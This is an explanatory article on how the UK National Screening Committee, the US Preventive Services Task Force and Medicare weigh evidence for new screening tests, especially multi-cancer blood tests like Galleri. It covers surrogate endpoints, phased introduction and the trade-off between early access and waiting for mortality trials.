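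In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee published two statements in *The BMJ* on the evidence it would need for newer tests. One of them, the *UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes*, covers trials of cancer screening in adults. LabMedica's summary, *Position Statements Outline Evidence Standards for Multi-Cancer Detection Tests* (2026), reports that the committee's benchmark is still randomised trials that show fewer deaths. The committee can consider a fall in late-stage cancer when it weighs benefits and harms, but not as a substitute for a fall in deaths, because nobody has a reliable way to validate such surrogates for screening.

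Regulators are similarly cautious about surrogates in trials of treatments. Sasieni and colleagues explain that regulators require, at a minimum, that the surrogate predict the outcome in individual patients and that the treatment's effect on the surrogate predict its effect on the outcome. Cancer stage clearly meets the first requirement, but researchers still disagree about whether it meets the second.

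Some of the other proposed surrogate endpoints are worse because overdiagnosis can improve the results. The UK National Screening Committee's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) lists three of this kind among those researchers have suggested, namely higher detection rates, more early-stage cancers and a larger share of small tumours.

The committee supports starting some programmes before the final results on deaths are available. It suggests that health services introduce them in phases that can be reversed, and set criteria in advance for continuing or withdrawing them. Early results could then justify a limited start, but researchers would still have to count deaths.

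A phased introduction works as a large randomised trial if the health service chooses at random who is offered the test first and the others wait long enough. Offering a test to a random half of a million people would put 500,000 in each group, more than the 371,400 per group needed to confirm a fall in deaths from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000. If keen hospitals start first instead, the comparison is less reliable because their patients may differ from everyone else's.

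The UK already introduces some screening provisionally. In March 2026, Scotland began testing newborns for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, for an initial two years. An earlier evaluation of screening for severe inherited immune deficiency will run longer than planned, partly so that researchers can follow the children for five years. The extension is reasonable, but it suggests how a temporary programme can become a lasting one.

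The *UK National Screening Committee position statement on evidence required* covers multi-cancer tests. According to LabMedica, the evidence should match the intended use, such as testing everyone, testing people at high risk, or adding the test to existing breast, bowel and cervical screening. AcademicJobs' *UK NSC Issues Landmark Position Statements on Multicancer Detection Tests* reports that the committee wants developers to specify this use from the start because an established programme is extremely difficult to scale back or withdraw. This difficulty is also the main weakness of introducing a test on the understanding that the decision can be reversed.

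The UK National Screening Committee also wants researchers to report results for each type of cancer where feasible. A test could reduce deaths from lung cancer, for example, while mostly causing overdiagnosis of another type, and the combined result would hide this. In *Multi-cancer tests in screening* (2025), it asked what laboratories should report if detecting a particular cancer does more harm than good. Laboratories could withhold those results, but a patient might reasonably object to not being told.

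Less evidence may be enough when AI takes over a task within a programme that already works. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee (2026) opened a consultation on software that grades photographs in diabetic eye screening. If the software refers mostly the same patients for treatment as human graders do, accuracy studies could be enough. If it finds much milder disease, those studies can't show whether treating the additional patients helps.

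### The American task force

The US Preventive Services Task Force also compares benefits with harms but does not consider costs. It gives an A or B to services it recommends, a C to those it would offer selectively, a D to those it advises against, and an I where the evidence is insufficient.

The US Preventive Services Task Force's grades have mostly followed the trials that counted patient outcomes. It gave CT screening of heavy smokers a B in 2021, and gave a D to screening for thyroid cancer in 2017 and ovarian cancer in 2018. In 2022 it found the evidence on screening for atrial fibrillation insufficient. It gave PSA testing a C in 2018 for men aged 55 to 69, leaving each man to decide with his doctor. The UK National Screening Committee looked at much of the same evidence and advised against a PSA screening programme for men in general, so committees that agree deaths are important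 can still disagree about how to weigh them against harms.

Most private insurers in the US must cover services graded A or B without charging the patient.

### Who pays for multi-cancer tests?

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, generally covers screening only if Congress has authorised it or the Task Force has given it an A or B grade. Medicare does not cover Galleri, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA advisers to weigh cancer blood test*. TRICARE, which insures military families, added limited coverage of the test in 2025.

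On 3 February 2026, President Trump signed a law that allows Medicare to cover multi-cancer tests. Congress Docket's *Nancy Gardner Sewell Medicare Multi-Cancer Early Detection Screening Coverage Act* explains that a test must first have FDA approval, and Medicare officials must then decide separately whether to cover it.

Published accounts differ on when coverage would start and which ages would qualify. Legisletter's *S. 339* (2026) describes a bill under which coverage could start in 2028 for people under 68, with an exception if the test later earned a high federal grade. The wire story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, which describes the law that Congress passed, gives 2029 and ages 50 to 65. If the wire story is right, few people on Medicare would qualify at first, since most join at 65.

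The same story says that coverage will depend on clinical benefit. If the FDA approves Galleri without considering this benefit, Medicare officials may have to judge whether the test helps patients. Medicare and GRAIL are already studying how the test performs among people on Medicare, but such studies are usually not randomised.

### Early access or waiting?

The argument for early access starts from the fact that few people can be screened for the cancer that will kill them. Prevent Cancer Foundation's *Multi-Cancer Early Detection* notes that routine screening is recommended for only a few of more than 200 types of cancer. If a test works, people it could have saved will die while trials continue, and some patients would rather accept an uncertain benefit than wait.

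The argument for waiting is that a test harms people whether or not it prevents deaths. In *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works*, Vohnoutka reports that oncologists worry about false positives, unnecessary procedures and false reassurance. Someone with a negative result might ignore symptoms or skip a colonoscopy, which is known to prevent cancer. Delay does harm only if the test works, and the trials of neuroblastoma screening and chest X-rays showed that a plausible test may not.

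Governments can also be tempted to accept weak evidence. Medical Brief describes a *BMJ* investigation into plans for an NHS pilot of Galleri with up to a million tests. Leaked documents indicated that the pilot's planned success criteria were unsuitable for justifying a national programme. A successful test would have helped the NHS meet its target of diagnosing 75% of cancers at an early stage by 2028, and overdiagnosed cancers would count towards that target.

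Early access is easier to defend if it produces the missing evidence. A health service with a limited supply of tests could offer them by lottery, follow everyone who entered, and compare those who were offered a test with those who weren't. Ordinary sales don't provide this comparison. By September 2025, GRAIL had sold more than twice as many tests as the laboratory ran in the NHS-Galleri trial, but nobody can tell from those sales whether testing will help the buyers live longer.
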